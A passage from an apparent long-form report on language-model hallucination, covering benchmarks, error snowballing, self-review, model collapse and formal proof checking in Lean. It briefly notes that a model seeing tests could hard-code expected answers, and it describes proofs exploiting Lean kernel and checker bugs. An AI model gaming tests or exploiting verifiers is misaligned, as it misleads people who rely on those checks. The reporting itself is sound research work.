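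In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate rose as conversations went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the models' own mistakes, which stay in the context and influence later answers. GPT-5.2, with thinking switched off, repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-round references in later rounds, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. This is a modest amount of copying, and the later questions also differed from the first ones and may have been harder. In programming the rate fell, because conversations started with building a whole program and narrowed to fixing one function.

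A smaller test in the same paper suggests that search is most needed for questions about real but obscure things. Models abstained more often when asked about invented artworks and papers than when asked about real but obscure ones. The training data probably contains some trace of the real items, enough to prompt a guess but too little to make it accurate.

### A year of memories

A private life is a harder subject than a research paper, because most of its events were never written down. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) compared a machine-written autobiography with records of Renze's own life. In 2025, Renze used ChatGPT to draft a book with a first-person anecdote for each of 366 days. The documented inputs were a template, two sample days with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. A language model then checked each anecdote against two memoirs, Renze's published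 writing and talks, and other records.

The records confirmed 12 of the 366 anecdotes, mostly public facts about Renze's career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. They contradicted 19 others. Across the book, ChatGPT invented children and a history of ocean sailing for Renze. The records neither confirmed nor contradicted the remaining 335 anecdotes, many of which put real employers and places into scenes that no record mentions.

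In August 2026, Renze repeated the exercise with newer models for 60 of the days. Two models received the original inputs. In a third run, GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from the records that matched the day's quotation, with instructions to use only confirmed material and to say when it didn't know.

| 60 days | Scene confirmed | Real setting, scene unconfirmed | No link to the records | Failed verification |
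|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2025 entries | 1 | 16 | 43 | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.4 without records | 0 | 1 | 59 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 without records | 0 | 14 | 46 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with records | 10 | 26 | 24 | 83.3% |

With the records, GPT-5.4 went from no confirmed scenes to ten, which is very unlikely to be chance. Entries with any recognisable link to Renze's life rose from one to 36, but this change is less certain because raters often disagreed about whether a real employer in the background counted as a link. Two independent re-checks agreed with the original audit 95 and 98 per cent of the time on whether a scene was confirmed.

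Five entries in six still failed when the model had the records, but some of those may have been true, since a true memory that nobody wrote down would also fail. Renze didn't run genuine memories through the same check, so we don't know what score an honest autobiography would get. The rating scheme also has no category for an entry that leaves the scene out, although the instructions allowed the model to say that it didn't know. All the raters were language models, and the entries they checked covered only one person's life.

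The failure rate without records is more informative. Newer models did no better than older ones, because most of these events are arbitrary facts that were never in the training data. Only the records could supply them, and for some quotations even the records may not have contained a suitable story.

### Memory, search, documents and images

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested models in four situations: answering from memory, answering with a search tool, writing from a supplied document, and answering questions about an image. Google DeepMind (2025) launched the tests with Kaggle, a data science platform that runs them and keeps some questions private. The scores below are from December 2025, and developers have since replaced all of these models.

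| Accuracy | Memory | Search | Document | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% | 69.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% | 69.6% | 44.1% |
| o3 | 57.1% | 74.8% | 36.2% | 39.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% | 62.1% | 39.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7% | 60.0% | 69.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% | 58.3% | 41.5% |

Each column has its own questions and its own standard, so the differences across a row don't show that search adds 22 points for GPT-5, or that an image makes answers worse than having no source at all.

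The memory questions ask for single facts from Wikipedia, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. The researchers kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer from memory. Search questions often need several steps, such as finding the birth years of three Olympic boxers and adding them together. In the document test, a model writes a long response using only the text supplied. In the image test, it has to cover the essential facts without contradicting the image, common knowledge or a human-written list of facts.

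One row is close to a controlled comparison. The researchers dropped every search question that Gemini 2.5 Flash had answered correctly without searching, so its score without search on the remaining questions was zero. With search, it answered 60 per cent of them correctly. This overstates the benefit somewhat, since the model might have got a few right on a second attempt without searching, but most of the gain must come from what it found.

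Comparisons within a column are also fair, and suggest that search narrows the gap between models. Across the paper's 15 models, accuracy ranged from 16 to 76 per cent without search and from 60 to 84 per cent with it. GPT-5 mini stored few of the facts and, without search, declined to answer two-thirds of the questions. With search, it gave a definite answer far more often, and 87.5 per cent of those answers were right, about the same as for Gemini 3 Pro.

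Knowing many facts and keeping to a document are different skills. In the table, o3 was second on the memory questions but last on documents, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best document score but scored poorly on the memory questions. A company that wants summaries of its own contracts would therefore learn little from the memory scores in the first column.

Google built these tests and its own models did well on them, so the results call for some care. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the memory answers, and it had also produced the draft answers used to choose which questions to keep. The researchers compared its grades with those of a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the rankings stayed the same. Human annotators also checked the answers. Some search questions were selected because an earlier Gemini model had failed them, so the selection didn't always favour Google.

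The image scores are probably too low. When Cheng and colleagues compared the image judge with people, people had also marked only 63.4 per cent of the contradictions the judge reported, and the judge found 78.3 per cent of the contradictions people marked. Dividing the second figure by the first shows that the judge reported about 24 per cent more contradictions than people did. It failed one good description of a mural for saying that the artist's signature was in white inside the painting, when the signature is in black below it.

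Other groups have found it hard to automate such judgements. The software company Vectara has published hallucination rates for model summaries since 2023, using a small detection model. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the company built a new judge because of the limitations of such detectors. The new judge uses examples of hallucinations that people have labelled.

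### When the image is there and the model misreads it

Unlike the models that described deleted images, a model taking the FACTS image test has a picture to look at, but it can still misread it. One model shown a butterfly of the South and Central American genus *Racta* identified it as *Thymelicus*, citing its colour and hooked antennae, and went on to suggest two European species. Because of the first mistake, the model made further claims that were accurate for a different insect.

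By November 2026, leading models rarely made mistakes of this kind when they answered an easy question once, but they were less reliable over repeated attempts. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, based on ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question.

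Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with questions about text. That makes sense if the model has already lost or misread the relevant detail by the time it starts to reason, since more reasoning about a misread gauge still starts from the wrong number. For someone who uses a model to read photographs of meters or labels, the 86 per cent matters more than the 98, because they will keep giving it the same kind of image.

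### Passages that don't contain the answer

Text can also fail a model, either because the search returned the wrong page or because the right page lacks the fact in question.

*HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tests the second case by asking models for a figure that a long document doesn't contain. It has 204 questions and places material at the beginning, middle and end of the context. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 avoided making up evidence 98.1 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4 per cent. Claude Fable 5 scored 100 per cent, but it ran as an agent, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

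These are good results for an awkward task, but a rate of 98 per cent still leaves about four invented figures in 204 questions. Each would come with a real document attached, so an analyst who checked only that the document existed would accept all four.

### When memory and the passage disagree

A model given a source passage can also draw on its memory, and the two sometimes conflict. The model will make a mistake if it relies on outdated memory or follows an incorrect passage. Suppose a local history website gives the right founding date for a place 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent of the model's. The model's memory of founding dates is almost always right for Quebec but usually wrong for a hamlet.

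| | Quebec | Hamlet |
|---|---|---|
| Right from memory | 99.5% | 40% |
| Right if the model always follows the website | 95% | 95% |
| Chance that the website is right when the two disagree | 9% | 92% |

Following the website raises accuracy from 40 to 95 per cent for the hamlet but multiplies the errors by ten for Quebec. The calculation assumes that two wrong dates never match. It also ignores the possibility that the model learned its date from the same website, which would make agreement between them very weak evidence. Still, the calculation explains why sources can greatly improve answers about obscure facts and slightly worsen answers about famous ones.

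A model should therefore rely more on a passage when its own recall is weak. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models do this, using more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. They altered the answers in the accompanying passages, sometimes slightly and sometimes absurdly, and gave the questions and passages to six leading models of the time. When a model had answered correctly without the passage, it still adopted the passage's wrong answer more than 60 per cent of the time. This happened less often when the altered value was far from the truth or when the model's confidence in its original answer had been high.

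So the models used both their memory and the page, but they relied heavily on the page. In ordinary use this would often be right, since most pages are not deliberately altered. It becomes dangerous when somebody plants a false page, or when the error is small enough to look plausible. A model may answer from memory when the page gives a drug dose that is wrong by a factor of a hundred, but repeat one that is wrong by a factor of two.

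Telling a model to use only the source doesn't protect against errors in the source, and an answer that repeated those errors would get full marks on the FACTS document test.

### Legal research, news and hospital records

Commercial tools combine these problems, and users rarely know which one they have encountered. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested legal research products that retrieve cases and statutes before answering, using more than 200 questions. Most of the legal questions in HalluHard come from this study. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

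In 2024 tests, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 per cent of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 per cent. GPT-4, with no legal database, hallucinated on 43 per cent of the same questions. The products may have used different underlying models, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the databases. Current products and chatbots are probably at least as reliable as these figures suggest.

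One of the errors shows how a genuine source can mislead. Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which was the law for three decades until the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. A check that compared the answer only with the text of *Casey* would have missed the error. To catch it, the tool would also have needed the 2022 decision and a rule that later decisions take priority.

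For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters reviewed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 per cent, and major inaccuracies 20 per cent. ChatGPT, for example, named Francis as the current pope after his death in April 2025.

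The assistant could have taken an answer like that from an old article it found, or from memory without checking a newer article. The journalists saw only the finished answers, so they couldn't tell which. The study also didn't include answers without sources for comparison. It does show that problems with attribution were more common than problems with accuracy, which fits the HalluHard finding that a link to a real page often gives less support than it appears to.

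*Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) compared summaries that physicians and a language model wrote from the same hospital records. Doctors reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or the model had written each one. The model's summaries averaged 2.9 errors, counting omissions as well as false statements, and the physicians' averaged 1.8. The reviewers rated the overall quality of the two sets about the same. Doctors who write these summaries often know the patient as well as the file, which can help them notice errors in it.

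## What happens when generated text becomes its own source?

Each sentence a language model writes becomes part of the context for what it writes next, so one false claim can lead to others in the same answer. Something similar can happen when a model reviews its own work and, over years, when developers train new models on web pages that older models wrote.

### How one mistake leads to another

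In 2023, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not a prime number because it equals 13 × 745. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. Asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this a snowballed hallucination, a false claim that a model makes to support an earlier one but rejects when shown it alone.

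"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 500 yes-or-no questions in each of three subjects: prime numbers, the universities US senators attended, and flight connections between cities. In over 95 per cent of cases, the models answered "yes" or "no" before writing any working. GPT-4 got only 17 per cent of the questions right and ChatGPT 40 per cent. The researchers then put the false claim from each wrong explanation to the same model in a new session. ChatGPT rejected 67 per cent of these claims and GPT-4 rejected 87 per cent.

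Both results should be read with some caution. All 500 questions on a subject had the same right answer, so a model that habitually answered "no" to questions about primes would appear to fail almost completely. The same habit would also help it reject false claims. But the order of writing clearly mattered, because when the prompt told the models to think step by step before answering, they got every senator question right and at most 10 per cent of the prime questions wrong.

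Later researchers planted the errors themselves, which gives better evidence of cause. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up a word each turn and add its number to a running total. If a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of making no errors falls to one half after 69 steps. Real models did worse than this calculation predicts because their accuracy fell as the task went on.

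To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Even very large models, which were almost perfect when the history was correct, did worse when it contained errors. The exception was Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode on, in which it writes out its working before each answer. Its accuracy stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because its working didn't refer back to those answers.

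Other tests find the same effect in conversations. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that one earlier mistake in the context lowered performance by 10 to 42 per cent, and five mistakes lowered it by 24 to 62 per cent. More than three-quarters of the wrong answers that seven open models chose on a multiple-choice test repeated a mistake already in the conversation. In *MedBench v5* (2026), which tests models on clinical cases, missing or delayed evidence had little effect on how many new unsupported claims models made, but it made them more likely to keep earlier ones and use them in a diagnosis. In HalluHard, models also repeated some of their own wrong references.

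### Do larger models snowball more?

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that bigger models are less reliable because their fabrications cluster more. In the smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim made the next claim 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the figure was 1.71.

The title overstates this result. After a supported claim, the smallest model's next claim was unsupported 74 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the larger model. Multiplying these rates by the figures above gives about 80 and 50 per cent after an unsupported claim. The larger model's mistakes cluster more, but it makes fewer of them in either situation. Some of the clustering could come from hard stretches within an answer, though Chakrabarti tried to allow for topic difficulty.

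Semantic entropy, a measure of disagreement among repeated answers, was 28 to 34 per cent lower for fabrications that followed another fabrication than for the first in a run. Once a false premise is in the context, the model's answers agree with each other more, so a detector that relies on disagreement is more likely to miss later fabrications.

Missing knowledge may explain only a minority of errors in long chains of reasoning. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model find the faulty step in wrong answers from two small Qwen3 models and rewrite it as a separate question. The small model answered that question correctly in nearly 70 per cent of the cases with a hallucination. This figure probably overstates how much the models knew, since a model that gets a fact right half the time will sometimes, by chance, get it wrong in the chain and right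 when asked separately.

When several agents work in sequence, early errors also become harder to check. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a four-stage process in which a wrong figure at the start becomes part of a narrative and finally an approved conclusion. The share of hallucinations that got through was 42 percentage points lower when the same tools were used between stages rather than at the end. The first check caught 75 per cent of hallucinations, because at that point a program could still compare a bare number with a reference value.

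### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to check its own answer. Several early papers reported that this worked, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of the gains depended on an answer key. Review stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, even random guessing would raise the score on multiple-choice questions.

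| Accuracy | First answer | After one review, no key | After review with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 85.5% |

In one case, GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5, would cost $75. When the next prompt told it to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that wasn't there. Having copies of a model debate each other didn't improve on simple voting either. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0 per cent on the mathematics problems, compared with 88.2 per cent for a majority vote.

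Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that explains why accurate models have the least to gain. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *r* the share of wrong answers that review repairs and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h$$

Suppose review repairs 30 per cent of wrong answers and spoils 2 per cent of right ones. A model that starts at 50 per cent accuracy gains 15 points and loses 1, but one that starts at 95 per cent gains 1.5 points and loses 1.9, so review makes it slightly worse. For the second model to break even, review would have to repair wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

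Zhang tested 29 open models. Having them review their answers lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most on the mathematics problems, rising from 17 to 43 per cent, but it also changed 19 per cent of its initially correct answers to wrong ones.

Models correct their own answers much better when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logic puzzles in which they had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, which can be checked by substituting the values. Review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76 to 94 per cent. On other tests the gains were usually smaller, and on one set of multiple-choice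 reasoning questions, two of the five models got slightly worse. The study compared each review with a single first attempt, so using the same computation for several attempts and a vote might have produced some of the same gains.

We would expect this difference between tasks if review adds computation but no evidence. A model can recheck a formula because everything it needs is in the question. If it has given the wrong founding date for a hamlet, rereading the answer doesn't supply the right one.

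### What reasoning models changed

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether a model treats an error differently when the error is its own. Each test had two versions, one with a mistake such as 1 + 1 = 3 in the user's message and one with the same mistake in the model's unfinished reply. The "blind spot" is the relative drop in the correction rate from the first version to the second. For example, if a model corrects 80 per cent of the user's errors but only 28 per cent of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent.

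Across 14 models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5 per cent. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot by 89 per cent, so the models could often correct the mistake but usually didn't. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which contains many examples of mistakes being made and then corrected, whereas ordinary training data contains almost none.

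These errors were planted. When Tsui showed models errors they had made themselves, presented as a user's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent. ChatGPT and GPT-4 caught 67 and 87 per cent in a 2023 test, but that test isolated one simple false claim, while Tsui's required the model to find the error itself. A fresh session seems to help most when someone has already located the suspicious claim.

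Reasoning models also correct themselves less often than their long working suggests. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight of these models wrote after first reaching an answer to a mathematics problem. Over 90 per cent of these later passages confirmed the answer already given, and generally fewer than 2 per cent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The later passages took up 17 to 48 per cent of the text and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. This method doesn't count corrections made before the first answer, which may provide most of the benefit.

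Training can also improve deliberate review. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the rate at which review turned right answers into wrong ones fell from 15.8 to 1.4 per cent after training, and the trained model's second attempt scored 4.4 points higher than its first on a mathematics test. The model had no outside help during the test, but its training had rewarded correct answers.

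For questions the model can't check by itself, a useful review needs new information, such as a search result or the error message from running a program. Huang and colleagues recommended such outside feedback in 2023. Later results on reasoning models show that a model can learn to make better use of what is already in its context and parameters, but it still needs outside feedback for these questions.

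### Training on the output of earlier models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models that each learn from the previous model's output. They call the result model collapse. At first the models lose rare cases, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

A bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, shows how this can happen without any mistake in the fitting. Suppose that someone fits a bell curve to people's heights, draws *M* new heights from the curve, throws away the old data and fits a new curve to the new heights. Maximum-likelihood fitting chooses the curve that makes the *M* values most probable. If $\bar{x}$ is their average, the variance of that curve, which measures its spread, is

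$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(x_i-\bar{x})^2$$

If the old curve had mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the squared distances of the *M* values from *μ* would add up to *Mσ*² on average. But the formula measures distances from $\bar{x}$, which is always at least as close to the sample as *μ* is. This reduces the sum by $M(\bar{x}-\mu)^2$, which is *σ*² on average. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore (*M* − 1)*σ*²/*M*, and after *n* generations it is

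$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_n^2]=\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\sigma_0^2$$

With *M* = 100, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each generation, and about 37 per cent of it is left after 100 generations. A typical run keeps about 13 per cent, because a few runs with unusually large variance raise the average.

Dividing by *M* − 1 instead of *M* removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still eventually shrinks to zero, because random gains and losses multiply. For example, a gain of 10 per cent followed by a loss of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original.

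Model collapse can be very slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples. With a million samples, losing 63 per cent of the expected variance would take about a million generations. But real training doesn't fit its data this well, and *ForTIFAI* (2025) shows that the same example collapses much faster when the fitting is noisy.

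### How rare facts disappear

Rare items are at risk much sooner, because anything missing from one generation's data can't return in the next. Suresh and colleagues model this for words. If a rare word appears *λ* times in the original data, its chance of surviving *k* generations is approximately

$$1-e^{-\lambda g_k},\qquad g_1=1,\quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}$$

| Appearances in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
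|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

The same arithmetic applies to facts if we treat each one as a separate item. The founding date of Quebec would survive, but a date that appears only on one parish web page would probably disappear within a few generations. Models already get such rarely recorded facts wrong most often. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that languages with little written text could be affected earlier and more severely for the same reason.

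Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each token, so lower is better. Training on the original text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. In later generations, trained only on generated text, it was 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original text, the increase was minor. They generated the text with a method that favours the most probable continuations, which would remove rare material faster than random sampling would.

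### Keeping the original data

In these experiments, most or all of the original data disappears after the first generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding each new batch of generated text to it, using small language models trained on simple children's stories. The error on unseen stories rose with every generation when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the generated stories were added to them.

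A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. With replacement, each generation adds the same amount of error, so after 100 generations the total is 100 times that of the first. With accumulation, the newest batch is only one of *i* batches at generation *i*, and it adds 1/*i*² as much error:

$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64$$

The error in this model never exceeds 1.64 times the first generation's error, however many generations follow. A larger dataset isn't enough by itself, because when the researchers let the data grow but made all of it synthetic, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

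In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that even without collapse, too much synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone.

Filtering generated data can also help if the filter adds information the model didn't have. A program that discards wrong sums, for example, keeps those errors out of the next training set. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on mathematical working generated by stronger models, keeping only examples with the right final answer. Training on examples with more rechecking raised accuracy by about four points, mostly by improving the first answer. This shows that checked output can be good training data, but the study doesn't test collapse because it covers only one generation and uses a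 stronger teacher. A filter also can't restore a date that no longer appears in the data.

In practice, developers seem to accumulate training data more than they replace it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, presumably adding human and generated text to what it already had. Old web pages and books remain available, and developers select what they use. But the makers of closed models don't publish the proportions, so accumulation is an inference from how datasets have grown. The proofs that collapse is inevitable assume full replacement, which seems unlikely for general-purpose models.

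A model that avoids collapse can still get individual facts wrong. Suppose one parish page correctly dates a hamlet to 1852, and chatbot-written text on 20 other websites then gives the date as 1847. A developer who keeps every page still has the right date, but the wrong one will appear 20 times as often in the next model's training data. That model may then answer 1847 every time. Invented references in published papers could spread in the same way, though the biomedical test found little sign of this.

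## When is output reliable without an external referent?

A proof, a program, a protein design or a short story can be good even if it describes nothing that anyone has observed. But nobody can work out a hamlet's founding date from first principles, so a model that was never given the record can only guess.

### How a computer checks a proof

A proof shows that a statement follows from accepted assumptions, called axioms, by valid steps. Lean is a programming language in which people write proofs that a computer can check. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* compares a theorem to a function in an ordinary program. The hypotheses are the inputs, the conclusion is the type of the output, and the proof is the code that gets from one to the other. Here is a proof that "A and B" implies "B and A":

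```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A :=
  ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The input `h` pairs a proof of A with a proof of B. The last line returns them in the opposite order. If it returned `h.left` first, Lean would reject the proof, because a proof of A would be where a proof of B belongs. A small program called the kernel makes the final check, and it works the same way whatever A and B are about. Lean can also settle simple statements by calculation. In an example from the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, it accepts 2 + 2 ≠ 5 and rejects 1 ≠ 1.

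In August 2026, Claude agents used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in the 1990s. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof took 11 days and contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

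The agents made mistakes. One approved a false lemma after cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation where that wasn't allowed, much like concluding that *x* = *y* because *x*² = *y*². Another agent objected, and the first then found its error. Even without the objection, the false lemma couldn't have become part of the finished proof, because the kernel would have rejected any attempt to prove it. The agents' reviews saved time, but the result is reliable because the kernel checked the proof.

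The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, relies on the kernel even more. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean written with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no human-readable paper and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true, though they may need years to understand why.

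### Did it prove the right statement?

Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the statement it proves is the one its author meant. For example, someone formalizing Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes *p* and *q*, might write the equation as *n* − *p* − *q* = 0. But subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 4 − 7 is 0, and any two primes larger than *n* satisfy the equation. Lean would accept a short, valid proof of this statement, but it wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture.

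A theorem's name can also mislead. The Fermat project's theorems labelled "Ribet" and "Mazur" cover only the special cases the argument needs, and its documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. This doesn't weaken the final result, since the project also derives the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, Lean's main community library.

A formal statement can be correct but narrower than its headline. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that a smoothly moving fluid can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under the Navier–Stokes equations. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this establishes versions C and D of the official prize problem. The proof involves a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, so it does not show that a fluid can do this without one.

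The best protection is a statement that other people wrote and examined before the proof existed, because nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes such a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, formalized for Mathlib. The Lean and Mathlib communities put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

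### Can the checker be wrong?

The proof checker Lean is software, and in 2026 people found several ways to fool it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as proved. One part of Lean treated a piece of text as empty and another part did not, which produced a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. Listing the proof's axioms exposed the trick, because the proof relied on an extra axiom that lets Lean accept the result of compiled code.

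A bug in the kernel itself was more serious. In July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in mathematics. According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the disproof exploited a flaw in how the kernel handled certain definitions. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug. A separately written checker, nanoda, didn't share the flaw, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) notes that Kumar had shown how one proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

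The remedy was to use more checkers, including some that had been formally proved correct. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) describes writing one of the verified checkers, con-leche, just before the Riemann proof appeared. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that con-leche and nanoda both accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An invalid proof would pass only if it exploited an undetected bug that affected all the checkers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit Lean without being asked to.

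### Programs that pass their tests

Running a program exposes many mistakes without a document to check it against. If the code calls a function that doesn't exist, as some answers in HalluHard did, the user usually gets an error message immediately, whereas an invented reference in an essay causes no error.

Tests go further by comparing the program's results with expected ones, but they cover only some inputs. Suppose a model writes a program that calls a year a leap year if it is divisible by four. The program passes tests for 1608, 1609 and 2000, but it is wrong about 1700, 1800 and 1900, because century years are leap years only if divisible by 400.

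If a program fails on a share *f* of possible inputs, its chance of passing *n* random tests is

$$(1-f)^n$$

The leap-year program is wrong for three of the 400 years from 1601 to 2000, so *f* is 0.0075 and the program has a 47 per cent chance of passing 100 random tests. A programmer who knows the calendar would test 1900 first and find the error. A model that can see the tests could also write a program that stores the expected answers, which would pass every test but be useless for any other input.

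A formal proof can cover every input, but only for the properties someone thought to state. *who watches the watchers* describes two bugs in and around lean-zip, a file compression program with formal proofs of correctness. One was in the code that reads archives, which accepted the file sizes they declared without checking them. The other was in the Lean software that runs the program, where a 156-byte file with an extremely large declared size could overwrite memory. Neither bug contradicted a proof, because the proofs didn't cover those parts.

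A program's goal is also less stable than a theorem's. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* points out that many changes to software alter what it is supposed to do, while nobody can repair a proof by changing the theorem. Tests that were correct when written can therefore become outdated.

### Proteins that nature never made

In protein design, "hallucination" is the name of a method that works. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and networks such as trRosetta predict the distances between its parts from its sequence. In 2021, Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues used trRosetta in reverse to invent proteins, in a paper called *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination*:

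1. Start with a random sequence. The network's prediction is blurred, because random chains seldom fold.
2. Change one amino acid and predict the distances again.
3. Keep the change if the prediction becomes sharper, and occasionally even if it doesn't, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Repeat until the network predicts a definite shape.

The search measures sharpness by comparing the predicted distances with a background distribution that ignores the sequence. If *P* is the network's prediction for a pair of amino acids and *Q* the background, the difference is

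$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_d P(d)\log_2\frac{P(d)}{Q(d)}$$

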